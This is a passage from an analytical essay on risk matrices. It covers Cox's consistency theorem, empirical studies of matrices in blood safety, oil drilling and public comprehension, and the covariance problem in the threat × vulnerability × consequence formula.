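No grid can fully meet the third requirement. Hazards with the same risk *c* lie on the curve *f* = *c*/*s*, which slopes downwards, while the edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so the curve has to cut across cells. Cox applies the requirement only to the two extreme colours, green and red. A green curve passes through a green cell but no red one, and a red curve passes through a red cell but no green one. A cell that contains only one of these two kinds of curve must have that curve's colour, and a cell that contains both is yellow.

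All three requirements are modest. The first, for example, allows a yellow hazard to have a lower risk than a green one.

### The two lemmas

Cox's first lemma is that, in a weakly consistent matrix, a red cell and a green cell can't share an edge. If they did, the curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge would leave part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it, because the curve slopes. Hazards in that part of the green cell would then have a higher risk than hazards in that part of the red one.

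For example, suppose a vertical edge at *s* = 0.5 separates a green cell from a red one, and both cells cover frequencies from 0.5 to 1. A green hazard with *s* = 0.49 and *f* = 0.9 has a risk of 0.441, while a red hazard with *s* = 0.51 and *f* = 0.6 has a risk of only 0.306.

The second lemma is that a weakly consistent matrix can't have a red cell in its left column or bottom row. Every cell in the bottom row includes frequencies down to zero, and therefore risks down to zero. A hazard with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.001 has a risk of 0.0009, which is lower than the 0.01 risk of a hazard in the green corner with *s* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.1. If the first hazard were red, the matrix would not be weakly consistent. The same reasoning applies to the left column, where severity goes down to zero.

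The first lemma also means that a matrix needs at least three colours. With only red and green, any path of neighbouring cells from the green corner to the red corner would cross directly from green to red.

### The theorem and the colours it allows

Cox's theorem states that in a matrix that meets all three requirements:

- every cell in the left column and bottom row is green;
- no cell in the second column from the left or the second row from the bottom is red.

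The argument for the first part uses the curves of very low risk, which pass through every cell in the left column and bottom row, including the green corner. These curves are green because no red cell contains risks that low. By the second lemma, the cells in that column and row can't be red, and they stay green as long as none of the curves through them reaches a red cell. The second part follows from the first lemma, because a red cell in the second column or row would share an edge with a green one.

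A 2×2 matrix can't satisfy betweenness, because its green and red cells meet at a corner. Under the theorem, a 3×3 matrix with three colours has only one possible colouring.

| Frequency | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low | Green | Green | Green |

In a 4×4 matrix, there is also only one, with four red cells at the top right.

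In a 5×5 matrix, the theorem fixes the colour of the nine cells in the left column and bottom row, and rules out red in the seven cells next to them. The sizes of the bands determine the colours of the remaining nine cells, at the top right. With equal bands of 0.2, the colours are as follows.

| Frequency | Severity 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
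| 0.6–0.8 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 0.4–0.6 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 0.2–0.4 | Green | Green or yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0–0.2 | Green | Green | Green | Green | Green |

The centre cell can't be red because its lowest risk is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, while green hazards in the left column reach 0.2. Risks in the eight red cells are all at least 0.24. The highest risk in the cell marked "green or yellow" is 0.16, below every red cell, so it can be green. It can also be yellow because it lies between green and red cells.

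The theorem doesn't apply to every risk matrix. Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) notes that it depends on tacit assumptions as well as on the axioms. One of these concerns where the designer divides the scales. If a 3×3 matrix divides both scales at 0.5 and 0.6, a hazard in the top-left cell with *s* = 0.49 and *f* = 0.99 has a risk of 0.485, while a hazard in the red cell with *s* = *f* = 0.61 has a risk of 0.372. Making the top-left cell green, as the theorem requires, would violate the first axiom. The second lemma also depends on the lowest bands reaching zero, so it wouldn't apply to a matrix that excluded hazards below some minimum frequency and severity.

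The matrices in use follow the lemmas better than they follow the theorem. In the military matrix of 2012, no High cell borders a Low one or lies in the Improbable row or the Negligible column. But five of the eight cells in that row and column are Medium, and the theorem requires all eight to be Low. The Northern Irish health scheme departs from the theorem in a similar way, by grading rare catastrophes such as the £4 million surgical error as moderate.

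### Whether expected loss is the right target

Designers have a reason to depart from the theorem. In the 5×5 table above, a hazard with a 19% chance of a near-worst-case loss is green. Someone averse to catastrophe would give it a higher priority, and may reject Cox's axioms because the axioms measure risk by expected loss.

This objection justifies some of the Medium ratings in the bottom row of the military matrix. It doesn't remove the reversals, because the first lemma holds for any continuous measure of risk that increases with both frequency and severity. If a designer counts a $10 million loss as 50 times as bad as a $1 million loss, the curves of equal risk change shape but still slope downwards and cut across the cells. Changing the measure only changes which pairs of hazards the matrix ranks wrongly. The second lemma also assumes that risk falls to zero with frequency. A designer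 who thinks a catastrophe deserves high priority however unlikely it is can reject that assumption and colour the bottom right of the matrix accordingly.

Glen Alleman, who works on crewed spaceflight, raised a different objection in a comment on the Eight to Late post. He argued that probability and impact are distributions rather than single numbers, so nobody can multiply them. The blog's author agreed that they are distributions, but said Cox's results apply when people define risk by a formula such as probability times impact. Uncertain quantities can be multiplied, contrary to Alleman's claim, although the average of the product depends on how the quantities vary together. His point also makes a matrix harder to use, because users have to put a hazard with many possible outcomes into one cell.

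### When the matrix does worse than chance

Cox's most quoted finding is that matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated (more frequent hazards tend to be less severe). A matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

For example, suppose a 2×2 matrix divides both the frequency and severity scales at 0.5. It rates a hazard High if both values are above 0.5, Low if both are below, and Medium otherwise. Suppose also that all the hazards lie on the line *f* = 0.75 − *s*, so frequency falls by as much as severity rises.

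| Severity | Frequency | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Along the whole line, every Low hazard has a higher product than every Medium one. The product is *s*(0.75 − *s*), which rises to a peak of about 0.141 at *s* = 0.375 and then falls. A hazard is Low when both values are below 0.5, which happens only when *s* is between 0.25 and 0.5. The product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 at each end of that range, higher inside it and lower outside it.

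If the hazards are spread evenly along the line, two-thirds of them are Medium. A manager who follows the ratings and eliminates one of these reduces the total expected loss by 0.073 on average. Eliminating a hazard chosen at random from all of them would reduce it by 0.094 on average.

The same result holds for every line *f* = *c* − *s* with *c* between 0.5 and 1, but not for every value of *c*. On the line *f* = 1.25 − *s*, frequency and severity have the same perfect negative correlation, yet the matrix never ranks a pair wrongly. The hazards near the middle of that line, which have the largest products, rate High instead of Low. Eight to Late therefore goes too far in presenting a random ranking as better whenever the correlation is negative. Cox claims only that matrices can be worse than useless.

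The matrix also does much better when frequency and severity are unrelated. If hazards are spread evenly over the square and the manager tosses a coin to rank those with the same rating, about 76% of pairs end up in the right order, compared with 28% along the line *f* = 0.75 − *s*.

### Why frequent hazards tend to be mild

Although the security consultant Talbot (2023) defends matrices in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, he gives several good reasons to expect a negative correlation between frequency and severity in a real risk register. An organisation that faces frequent catastrophes either deals with them or doesn't survive. Rare and trivial hazards, such as paper cuts, are not worth recording. That leaves frequent but minor hazards, such as slips and falls, and rare but severe ones, such as earthquakes.

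Talbot argues that most entries fall in the middle of a matrix because organisations fix the largest risks and don't record the smallest, whereas critics attribute the pattern to assessors' reluctance to choose extreme levels. But removing the top-right and bottom-left corners leaves a band of hazards running from the top left to the bottom right, and frequency and severity are negatively correlated within it. For example, suppose hazards are initially spread evenly over the square, so that frequency and severity are uncorrelated. If the organisation fixes those for which *f* + *s* is more than 1, and nobody records those for which it is less than 0.5, the correlation among the remaining hazards is −0.82.

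In that band, the 2×2 matrix is about as accurate as random guessing. Medium and Low hazards have the same average product, 5/48 or about 0.104, and in a pair with one of each, the Medium hazard has the larger product about 49% of the time. Cox's extreme result requires hazards that lie close to a line, but selection alone can make a coarse matrix worthless. Other researchers have since tested Cox's warning on actual hazards.

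Talbot replies that negative correlation challenges every method of risk assessment, since frequent minor hazards and rare severe ones need different management. He is right about management, but the matrix causes the ranking problem. Multiplying numerical estimates of a hazard's frequency and severity gives the same result whatever the correlation across the register. The estimates may be poor, particularly for rare events, but sorting them into two or five bands doesn't improve them. A separate problem arises when the factors of a single risk are uncertain and vary together.

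### The design defence

Talbot's main reply to Cox is that Cox's examples use badly designed matrices. He argues that hardly anyone uses a 2×2 matrix in practice, and that Cox's only table of consequences defines its levels poorly. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, adds that most of the flaws disappear when users define each hazard precisely, describe the levels clearly and combine the matrix with other tools. He has a commercial interest in the matter because he helped create software for building matrices.

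Better design lets a matrix rank more pairs of hazards with certainty. If hazards are spread evenly over the square, a 2×2 matrix can do this only for the one pair in eight that has one hazard in the High cell and the other in the Low cell. The 5×5 table above can do it for at least 23% of pairs, those with one hazard in red and the other in green. Cox estimates that typical matrices can compare less than 10% of pairs correctly and unambiguously. Talbot objects that no tool can do this for more than a small fraction of pairs. That is plausible when assessors know nothing beyond the level, but someone who knows that one loss would be £40,000 and another £4 million loses useful information by recording only a level.

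Talbot expects clear definitions to bring separate teams to similar or even identical ratings, and they would settle whether an accident rate refers to one aircraft or a fleet. But assessors can agree on the levels and still rank hazards in the wrong order. In the 3×3 matrix that Cox's theorem allows, with equal bands, a green hazard with *s* = 0.32 and *f* = 0.95 has a risk of 0.304, while a yellow hazard with *s* = *f* = 0.35 has a risk of only 0.123. Wherever two colours share an edge, some hazards on the lower-priority side have a higher risk than some on the other, so good design can limit the size of these errors but can't eliminate them.

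Bad designs are not rare. JPT's *Risk management*, an article in a magazine for petroleum engineers, reports that most of the papers its authors examined coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. The military standard is also widely used, so the fuel leak example is not contrived.

Talbot's sample matrix adds the likelihood and consequence levels, and he is wrong to say that multiplying them would give the same priorities. In the health-service register, multiplying puts the lost file (2 × 3) ahead of the surgical error (1 × 5), but adding puts the surgical error first, by 6 to 5. In his later article, Talbot himself says that multiplication sets matrices up to fail.

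The two sides are closer on how organisations should use the ratings. Cox warns that the categories can't show where to spend money, and Talbot agrees that the matrix isn't meant to do this. His example is a leaking kitchen pipe, which is a low risk but worth fixing because a plumber costs so little. The military's guidance only partly supports this view. The 2012 edition tells programmes to consider the cost, feasibility and effectiveness of each remedy. However, the 1993 edition's default terms for contracts that named no specific tasks required contractors to use the first sample matrix to prioritise hazards and decide which risks were acceptable.

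Removal costs can easily reverse the priorities. Suppose the High hazard in the earlier table, with an expected loss of $20,000, costs $50,000 to remove, and the Medium hazard, with an expected loss of $81,000, costs $5,000. A programme that worked down the ratings would start by spending $50,000 to avoid an expected loss of $20,000.

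## Tests of risk matrices on real hazards and real readers

Cox built his worst case from hypothetical hazards on a straight line. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the same failure among real hazards. They chose infections transmitted through donated blood because health agencies had made a concerted effort to estimate how often blood is contaminated after HIV and hepatitis C reached patients this way. Drinking water would have been another candidate, since water suppliers increasingly use matrices, but its monitoring data are of little use for estimating how many people fall ill.

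### Twelve infections in donated blood

The researchers took Canadian frequency estimates for 12 infections from 1987 to 1996. These ranged from less than one in a million to nine in ten, so each frequency level covered a tenfold band. The researchers rated severity themselves on five levels adapted from NHS criteria, with values of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. They measured actual risk by multiplying frequency by severity value. The matrix had four colours, from green (standard controls are enough) through yellow and orange to red (act immediately). Half of the infections are shown here.

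| Infection | Frequency | Severity value | Product | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein-Barr virus | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | Yellow |
| Cytomegalovirus | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | Yellow |
| TT virus | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | Green |
| HIV | 0.000001 | 100,000 | 0.1 | Green |
| Hepatitis B | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.01 | Green |
| Bacterial contamination | 0.000026 | 100 | 0.0026 | Green |

The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, so the data met Cox's condition under which a matrix can rank risks badly. Even so, the matrix never gave an infection a higher colour than one with a larger product of frequency and severity. Two infections were yellow and ten were green, so 20 pairs had different colours, and all 20 were in the right order. The other 46 pairs shared a colour, though the products of the green infections differed by a factor of more than 1,000. If a manager tossed a coin to rank infections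 of the same colour, about two-thirds of all pairs would be in the right order, far better than the 28% for the 2×2 matrix on Cox's line.

No infection was orange or red, probably because blood services had already dealt with the worst risks. To fill the gap, Vatanpour and colleagues fitted a curve to the 12 infections and generated four artificial ones from the limits of its prediction interval. Two of these were yellow, with products of 0.21 and 0.5, both lower than the green TT virus's product of 3. The researchers concluded that they had validated Cox's concern. They showed that reversals can occur, which already follows from his first lemma, but not that the matrix does worse than chance. Even with the artificial infections, only two of the 48 pairs of different colours are in the wrong order.

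The test was also easy. It measured actual risk using the matrix's own severity levels, with one value for each, so any two infections at the same level counted as equally severe. In a real register their severity would differ, and some of those differences would produce further reversals. The researchers also chose their bands after seeing how widely the frequencies varied, which a team assessing unfamiliar hazards can't do.

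Whether a matrix ranks hazards correctly also depends on the severity values chosen. The matrix gives HIV a lower priority than Epstein-Barr virus. Multiplying probability by severity gives the same order, because the researchers counted HIV as 1,000 times as severe. Someone who counted it as a million times as severe would consider the matrix's ranking a mistake.

### Thirty papers from the oil industry

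Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), examined published matrices instead of hazards. According to JPT, they searched an industry database and found 527 papers, 407 of them from 2000 or later. Of those 407, 68 promoted matrices as best practice and demonstrated one, and removing repeated examples left 30. The sample therefore represents what advocates of matrices publish, which may differ from what oil companies do.

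All 30 papers broke at least one of Cox's requirements. In eight, a yellow cell could contain a higher expected loss than the red cells. In one matrix, for example, a 5% chance of losing $250 million (an expected loss of $12.5 million) is yellow, while a 45% chance of losing $25 million (an expected loss of $11.25 million) is red. The top severity level in that matrix starts at $20 million and has no upper limit, so a $20 million loss gets the same level as a $50 billion loss, roughly what the 2010 Macondo blowout cost BP.

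Twenty-five of the papers gave the worst level the highest number, and five gave it the lowest, so in those five a small product meant a large risk. Thomas and colleagues applied both conventions to a published example in which a crew loses drilling fluid in one section of a well. The expected losses in the last column use their mid-range figures of $3 million, $12.5 million and $50 million for the three outcomes.

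| Outcome | Probability | Score if 6 is worst | Rank | Score if 1 is worst | Rank | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | 5 × 4 = 20 | 1 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 | $1.2 million |
| Well-control problem | 10% | 3 × 5 = 15 | 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 3 | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | 2 × 6 = 12 | 3 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 | $2.5 million |

The blowout ranks last if 6 is the worst level and first if 1 is the worst. The more common convention ranks the three outcomes in the reverse order of their expected losses, although the first two are nearly equal.

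This is in effect a relabelling reversal. Ranking by the smallest product of descending numbers gives the same order as ranking by the largest product of their reciprocals. The reciprocals of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, multiplied by 60 to make them whole numbers, are 10, 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60. A company that counts down from 6 to 1 therefore treats its worst level as twice as bad as the next one, and its second-lowest level as only a fifth worse than its lowest, probably without intending either ratio.

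The ranking of risks also depends on where the designer divides the scales. Thomas and colleagues kept the severity levels and the lowest probability band (1% or less) fixed, and made each higher band, except the open-ended top one, span a factor of *n*. Small changes in *n* produced three different rankings of the same outcomes.

| Width of band (*n*) | Severe fluid losses | Well-control problem | Blowout |
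|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| 2.20 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| 2.25 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 3 × 6 = 18 |

Between the first two rows, the lower edge of level 5 rises from 9.9% to 10.6%, so the well-control problem, at 10%, drops a level. Between the last two, the lower edge of level 4 rises from 4.8% to 5.1%, so the blowout drops a level. The example is sensitive to these small shifts because its probabilities are close to the edges, but real assessments can be too, since assessors like round numbers such as 5% and 10% and designers often put the edges there.

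Thomas and colleagues also looked for centring bias, assessors' reluctance to choose extreme levels. Six papers included enough rated outcomes to check. In these, assessors chose middle levels for 83% of the probability ratings but only 52% of the severity ratings. On a five-level scale, evenly spread ratings would put 60% in the middle three levels, so the severity ratings show no sign of centring bias. The share for probability is above 60%, but the selection of hazards that Talbot describes could also explain it.

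### The lie factor

A score can keep hazards in the right order and still misrepresent how far apart they are. To measure this, Thomas and colleagues adapted the lie factor, which Edward Tufte devised for misleading graphs. It divides the proportional change in the real quantity by the proportional change in the score:

lie factor = [(V₂ − V₁) ÷ V₁] ÷ [(S₂ − S₁) ÷ S₁]

Here V₁ and V₂ are the midpoints of two bands, and S₁ and S₂ are their scores. In the drilling matrix, severity level 3 covers losses from $250,000 to $1 million, with a midpoint of $625,000. Level 4 covers $1 million to $5 million, with a midpoint of $3 million. The midpoint loss rises by $2,375,000, or 380%, while the score rises by a third. The lie factor is therefore 3.8 ÷ ⅓ = 11.4. A score proportional to the loss would have a lie factor of 1.

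Thomas and colleagues write that none of the 30 papers gave enough figures for this calculation, yet they tabulate average lie factors for nine of them. The averages range from 1 to 745 for severity and from 3 to 5,935 for probability. These averages understate the distortion because the researchers left out top bands with no upper limit, which would make the factor infinite.

A high lie factor doesn't prove that a scale is badly designed. Even a carefully designed five-level scale has factors of 9, 18, 27 and 36 for its four steps if each level stands for ten times the one below. Users can still add the level numbers on such a scale, as they do in the maritime index. The distortion matters when people multiply the numbers or read a 4 as only slightly worse than a 3.

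### What readers take from the numbers

In *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues tested how members of the British public read risk matrices. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 1,426 people to see hypothetical flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph of text. Each likelihood level was five times the one below. Participants answered eight simple questions, such as which of two risks was more likely, and 18 harder ones that required them to compare the size of changes, such as which risk's likelihood had been reduced the most.

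Most people could read the matrix, averaging nearly seven out of eight on the simple questions. On the comparisons, they averaged 7.6 out of 18 with the standard matrix and 7.2 with the text, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the matrix with growing cells led to significantly higher scores than the text, with an average of just 7.75.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels. Half the participants saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told everyone that each level was five times greater than the one below. The average comparison score was 7.6 with the 1-to-5 labels and 10.4 with the others. Participants could use the 1-to-625 labels to read off the answers to some questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, but the advantage remained large when the researchers excluded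 those questions.

This result is some evidence that the lie factor matters in practice, because readers who knew that the levels rose fivefold still reasoned poorly when the numerals rose by one. The new labels would also improve the arithmetic. Where both axes do rise fivefold, the product of the labels approximates the product of the real quantities. Where the impact levels are only ordinal, however, a label of 625 implies a ratio that nobody has measured. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers could make a rough assessment look precise.

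The grid contributed much less than the labels. When the levels were explained in a separate key, people who read text with the new labels averaged 10.9, slightly more than the 10.3 for those who saw the standard matrix with the same labels, but this difference could easily be chance. Text did worse than the matrices when the explanations were included in the sentences, perhaps because the sentences became long and dense.

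*Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet from the researchers' institute, the Winton Centre, reports 7 correct answers with an ordinary matrix and 11 with a redesigned one that has both growing cells and the new labels. But people already averaged 10.9 with a standard grid that had the new labels and the explanations on its axes. Adding growing cells raised the average only to 11.1.

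The experiments tested comprehension under favourable conditions. Each display held one or two unnamed risks, whereas a real register may hold dozens. For the comparison questions, the researchers chose the risks' positions by hand, because only a limited number of positions gave an objectively right answer. In the first experiment, the format made no difference to people who had used matrices before, but there may have been too few of them to reveal an effect.

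### Colour

The same research group then tested for a boundary-crossing effect, in which people value a risk reduction more when it moves the risk into another colour on the matrix. In two randomised experiments, Proto and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between ways of reducing a risk or to state how much they would pay for one.

The two health-service schemes described earlier show why this could waste money. Suppose two hazards would each cost £5,000 (severity level 2). One remedy cuts the yearly probability of the first hazard from 11% to 9%. It saves an expected £100 a year and lowers the hazard's likelihood from level 4 to level 3 and its Northern Irish grade from high to moderate. Another remedy cuts the probability of the second hazard from 45% to 15%. It saves an expected £1,500 a year, but the hazard's likelihood stays at level 4 and its grade stays high.

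Proto and colleagues found some preference for crossing a boundary, especially among more numerate people, who are also the most likely to use matrices at work. The Winton Centre advises against colour when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them, but the evidence is weaker than that advice suggests. In the conclusion reproduced by the blog post *Color and Risk Evaluation*, Proto and colleagues call their findings preliminary, say the effect was not consistent across levels of impact, and make their recommendation subject to replication.

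In practice, people may have good reason to move a risk across a category boundary. Under the American military standard, the rating affects who must accept a risk, so a programme manager benefits from moving a hazard just below a boundary even if the expected loss barely changes. An experiment with hypothetical risks doesn't include that incentive.

More recent work on colour has tested displays other than risk matrices. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (Matzen, 2025) followed up an earlier finding that people underestimate wildfire risk when a map shows risk levels by transparency, and reports evidence that they take darker shades to mean more risk. Red itself does not reliably affect judgement. According to the scoping review *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, 28 of 50 results from one group of experiments on red and test performance showed no effect. If colour does mislead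 users of a matrix, the cause may be the sudden change of category more than the hue.

### Words for probability

Many matrices define their levels in words, and people understand those words very differently. In Leeds University Business School's podcast *Making sense of risk communications*, a researcher who works with Britain's weather service asks listeners to imagine an unlikely creature. Many will think of something mythical, such as a unicorn, which has a probability of zero, while a forecaster who calls an event unlikely may mean it has a 20% chance. On the Lincolnshire hospital scale, a catastrophe would score 1 × 5 = 5 at a probability of zero and 4 × 5 = 20 at 20%.

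Written definitions don't fully prevent readers from interpreting probability words differently. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) studied the wording of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. As Thomas and colleagues describe the results, participants had guidelines defining "very likely" as a probability above 90%, yet they gave it values from 43% to 99%. Budescu called this an illusion of communication, because writer and reader believe they agree when they don't.

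The oil papers differ even in how they define "frequent". In one, an event is frequent if it happens more than once a year, and in another, if it happens more than once in ten years. An event expected every two years is frequent in one matrix and only probable in the other. Of the scoring schemes in the 30 papers, 97% relied at least partly on words.

These findings count against Talbot's expectation that clear definitions will bring separate teams to similar ratings, but they don't refute it, because Budescu and colleagues studied people reading sentences, whereas a risk team chooses a level for a hazard with the definitions in front of it. A direct test would have several teams rate the same hazards independently.

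### The missing comparison

None of these studies shows whether organisations that use matrices make better decisions than they would with another method. Vatanpour and colleagues compared colours with calculated risks but didn't have anyone act on either. Sutherland and colleagues compared a matrix with text conveying the same assessment, so they tested a way of presenting risks, not of assessing them. According to JPT, Thomas and colleagues looked for published studies showing that matrices improve risk-management decisions and found none. Sutherland and colleagues later described a similar shortage of experiments on how people use and understand matrices.

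Thomas and colleagues conclude that those who recommend matrices must prove that the inconsistencies do no harm. They would replace matrices with decision analysis, which combines numerical probabilities with the value of each outcome. Krisper also favours quantitative methods. This is reasonable on arithmetic grounds, but a team that estimates probabilities badly, or takes so long over them that it considers only a few hazards, could still choose worse remedies than a team with a matrix. Whether this happens also needs to be tested by experiment.

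### The matrix as an aid to discussion

Defenders of matrices reply that accurate ranking isn't the main purpose of a matrix. Talbot argues that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating, that a matrix keeps a workshop on track, and that the order of the third and fourth risks on a list hardly matters if both need attention. He also notes that Cox advised using matrices "with caution" and did not call for abolishing them. Even Thomas and colleagues concede that a matrix may be better than nothing, since any method that makes people discuss risks will help.

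Talbot's example of the leaking kitchen pipe shows where the benefit might come from. In his hypothetical workshop, assessors first rate a slip on the water as unlikely. They raise that rating after checking the incident reports and finding more than seven such accidents in ten years. They also raise the consequence level when they realise that an injury would bring scrutiny from an internal committee. Both corrections are useful, but they come from checking records and thinking through consequences. A written list of questions about how often this had happened and what else it would lead to might have prompted the same corrections without any levels or colours.

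The claim that matrices help to screen risks has better support. The UK Ministry of Defence describes the matrix as a coarse tool that can show large differences in risk, and the blood infection results support that description. Each yellow infection had a product at least 13 times that of any green one, so a team that only wanted to pick out the largest risks would have succeeded. The 1,000-fold range among the green infections would matter only if the team then treated them as equally unimportant.

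People who use a matrix in this modest way may come to rely on it for more. Talbot finds matrices useful for setting priorities but warns that they become dangerous if the rating overrides common sense. Vatanpour and colleagues also want matrices to inform decisions without determining them, but they doubt that users will stay sceptical of something that looks so simple. They quote an objection from Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, that colours often take the place of decisions about spending.

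A trial could distinguish between these claims. Researchers would give the same case files to many groups of experienced assessors, and randomly assign each group a matrix, a list of questions without levels or colours, or a form for numerical estimates. The files would describe hazards, such as falls, legal claims and equipment failures, whose frequency and cost the researchers already knew from another organisation's records. Each group would spend a fixed budget on remedies, and the researchers would calculate how much loss those remedies would have prevented and record how many hours the group took.

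If the benefit comes from discussion, groups given only a list of questions should do as well as those given a matrix. If matrices are good for screening, groups using them should find most of the costliest hazards, and find them faster than groups making numerical estimates. Such a trial would be much less informative about rare catastrophes, because nobody knows their true frequencies well enough to score the answers.

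## Threat times vulnerability times consequence

Some organisations estimate probabilities and losses directly instead of choosing levels. In the United States, several methods for protecting infrastructure against terrorism use the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. A subsidiary of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) developed one of these methods, Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP). ASME's *All-Hazards Risk and Resilience* (2009) traces it to a White House conference in 2002, where more than a hundred executives asked for a consistent way to compare risks across industries. The method has seven steps, from listing a site's critical assets to choosing remedies, and ASME intended the site's own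 staff to finish them within a week. After Hurricane Katrina, ASME extended the method to natural disasters. By the time ASME left the field in 2011, it had tailored RAMCAP to eight sectors and produced a national standard with the American Water Works Association, according to *A Regional Resilience/Security Analysis Process for the Nation's Critical Infrastructure Systems* (Brashear, Meisinger and colleagues, 2011).

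Probabilities and dollars are ratio-scale quantities, so relabelling cannot change the order of their products. ASME's guide also supplies scales that group vulnerability and losses into ranges, which allows range compression. Even exact figures can give a wrong answer if the factors are correlated and an analyst multiplies their averages. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) examines RAMCAP as a specific case and lists the failure to adjust for such correlations among the formula's fundamental weaknesses.

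### When vulnerability and consequence vary together

The chance that an attack succeeds and the loss it causes both depend on conditions such as the time of day, the weather and the number of guards. Let V be the probability of success, C the loss, and E[ ] an average over those conditions. The covariance of V and C measures how far they tend to be high together:

Cov(V,C) = E[(V − E[V]) × (C − E[C])]

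Multiplying out the brackets gives

Cov(V,C) = E[VC] − E[V]E[C] − E[V]E[C] + E[V]E[C]

The last two terms cancel, so

E[VC] = E[V]E[C] + Cov(V,C)

The average of the product therefore equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Multiplying the averages understates the risk when the covariance is positive, as it is if attacks succeed most easily when they would do the most damage, and overstates it when the covariance is negative, as it is if they succeed most easily when they would do the least. The two calculations agree only if the covariance is zero, as it is when V and C are independent.

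For example, suppose two sites each face two equally likely conditions. Losses are in millions of dollars.

| Site | Condition | V | C | V × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a railway station | Off-peak | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| A, a railway station | Rush hour | 0.8 | 90 | 72 |
| B, an office block | Day, with many guards | 0.2 | 100 | 20 |
| B, an office block | Night, with few guards | 0.8 | 20 | 16 |

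Multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 50 = 25 for site A and 0.5 × 60 = 30 for site B, so a manager would protect the office block first. But the true average is (2 + 72) ÷ 2 = 37 for site A and (20 + 16) ÷ 2 = 18 for site B. An attack on the station would cause about twice the loss on average, so the manager's order is a rank reversal. Multiplying the averages leaves out the covariance, which is +12 at the station and −12 at the office block. These two errors happen to cancel in the total, which is 55 either way.

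This correlation is between the factors of a single risk, unlike the correlation across a whole register of hazards that can make a matrix do worse than chance. It can't be calculated from the averages alone. The magnitude of the covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which is 0.3 × 40 = 12 at each site. With the same averages and spreads, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 13 to 37 for the station and from 18 to 42 for the office block.

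How much this matters depends on how widely the factors vary. As a share of the product of the averages, the error equals

correlation × (standard deviation of V ÷ E[V]) × (standard deviation of C ÷ E[C])

At the station this is 1 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. If each factor's standard deviation were a tenth of its average, the error would be at most 1%, and multiplying the averages would do no harm.

Rare extremes can make the error very large. Suppose that on 99 days in 100 a coastal plant's flood defences have a 1% chance of failing, and a failure would cost $1 million. On the remaining day, a severe storm raises the chance to 90% and the cost to $1 billion. Multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of about $0.2 million a day, but the true figure is about $9 million, 43 times as much.

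The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) notes that even mature risk assessments are often uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 or more, which is much larger than an error of 48%. But ignoring covariance understated the risk at one site and overstated it at the other, which can change their order, whereas an error that inflates every site's figure by the same factor leaves the order unchanged.

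### Conditional factors as the repair

An analyst can keep the product and still account for these correlations by making each factor conditional on the ones before it. Now let T be the event that an attack occurs and V the event that it succeeds. If only a successful attack causes a loss, then

expected loss = P(T) × P(V given T) × E[C given T and V]

This equation holds whatever the correlations, because it follows from the definitions of conditional probability and conditional average. RAND, an American research organisation, recommended this version of the formula in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005).

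Using the average loss from successful attacks as the third factor corrects the error at both sites. Attacks on the station are four times as likely to succeed at rush hour as off-peak, so four-fifths of successful attacks happen at rush hour. Their average loss is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 74, not 50, and the product becomes 0.5 × 74 = 37. At the office block, four-fifths of successful attacks happen at night, so their average loss is 36, not 60, and the product becomes 0.5 × 36 = 18.

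The probability of an attack can also vary with conditions. Suppose each site has a 2% chance of being attacked in a year, and that three-quarters of attacks on the station would come at rush hour and three-quarters of attacks on the office block would come during the day.

| Site | P(T) | P(V given T) | E[C given T and V] | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, station | 0.02 | 0.65 | 83.8 | 1.09 |
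| B, office block | 0.02 | 0.35 | 54.3 | 0.38 |

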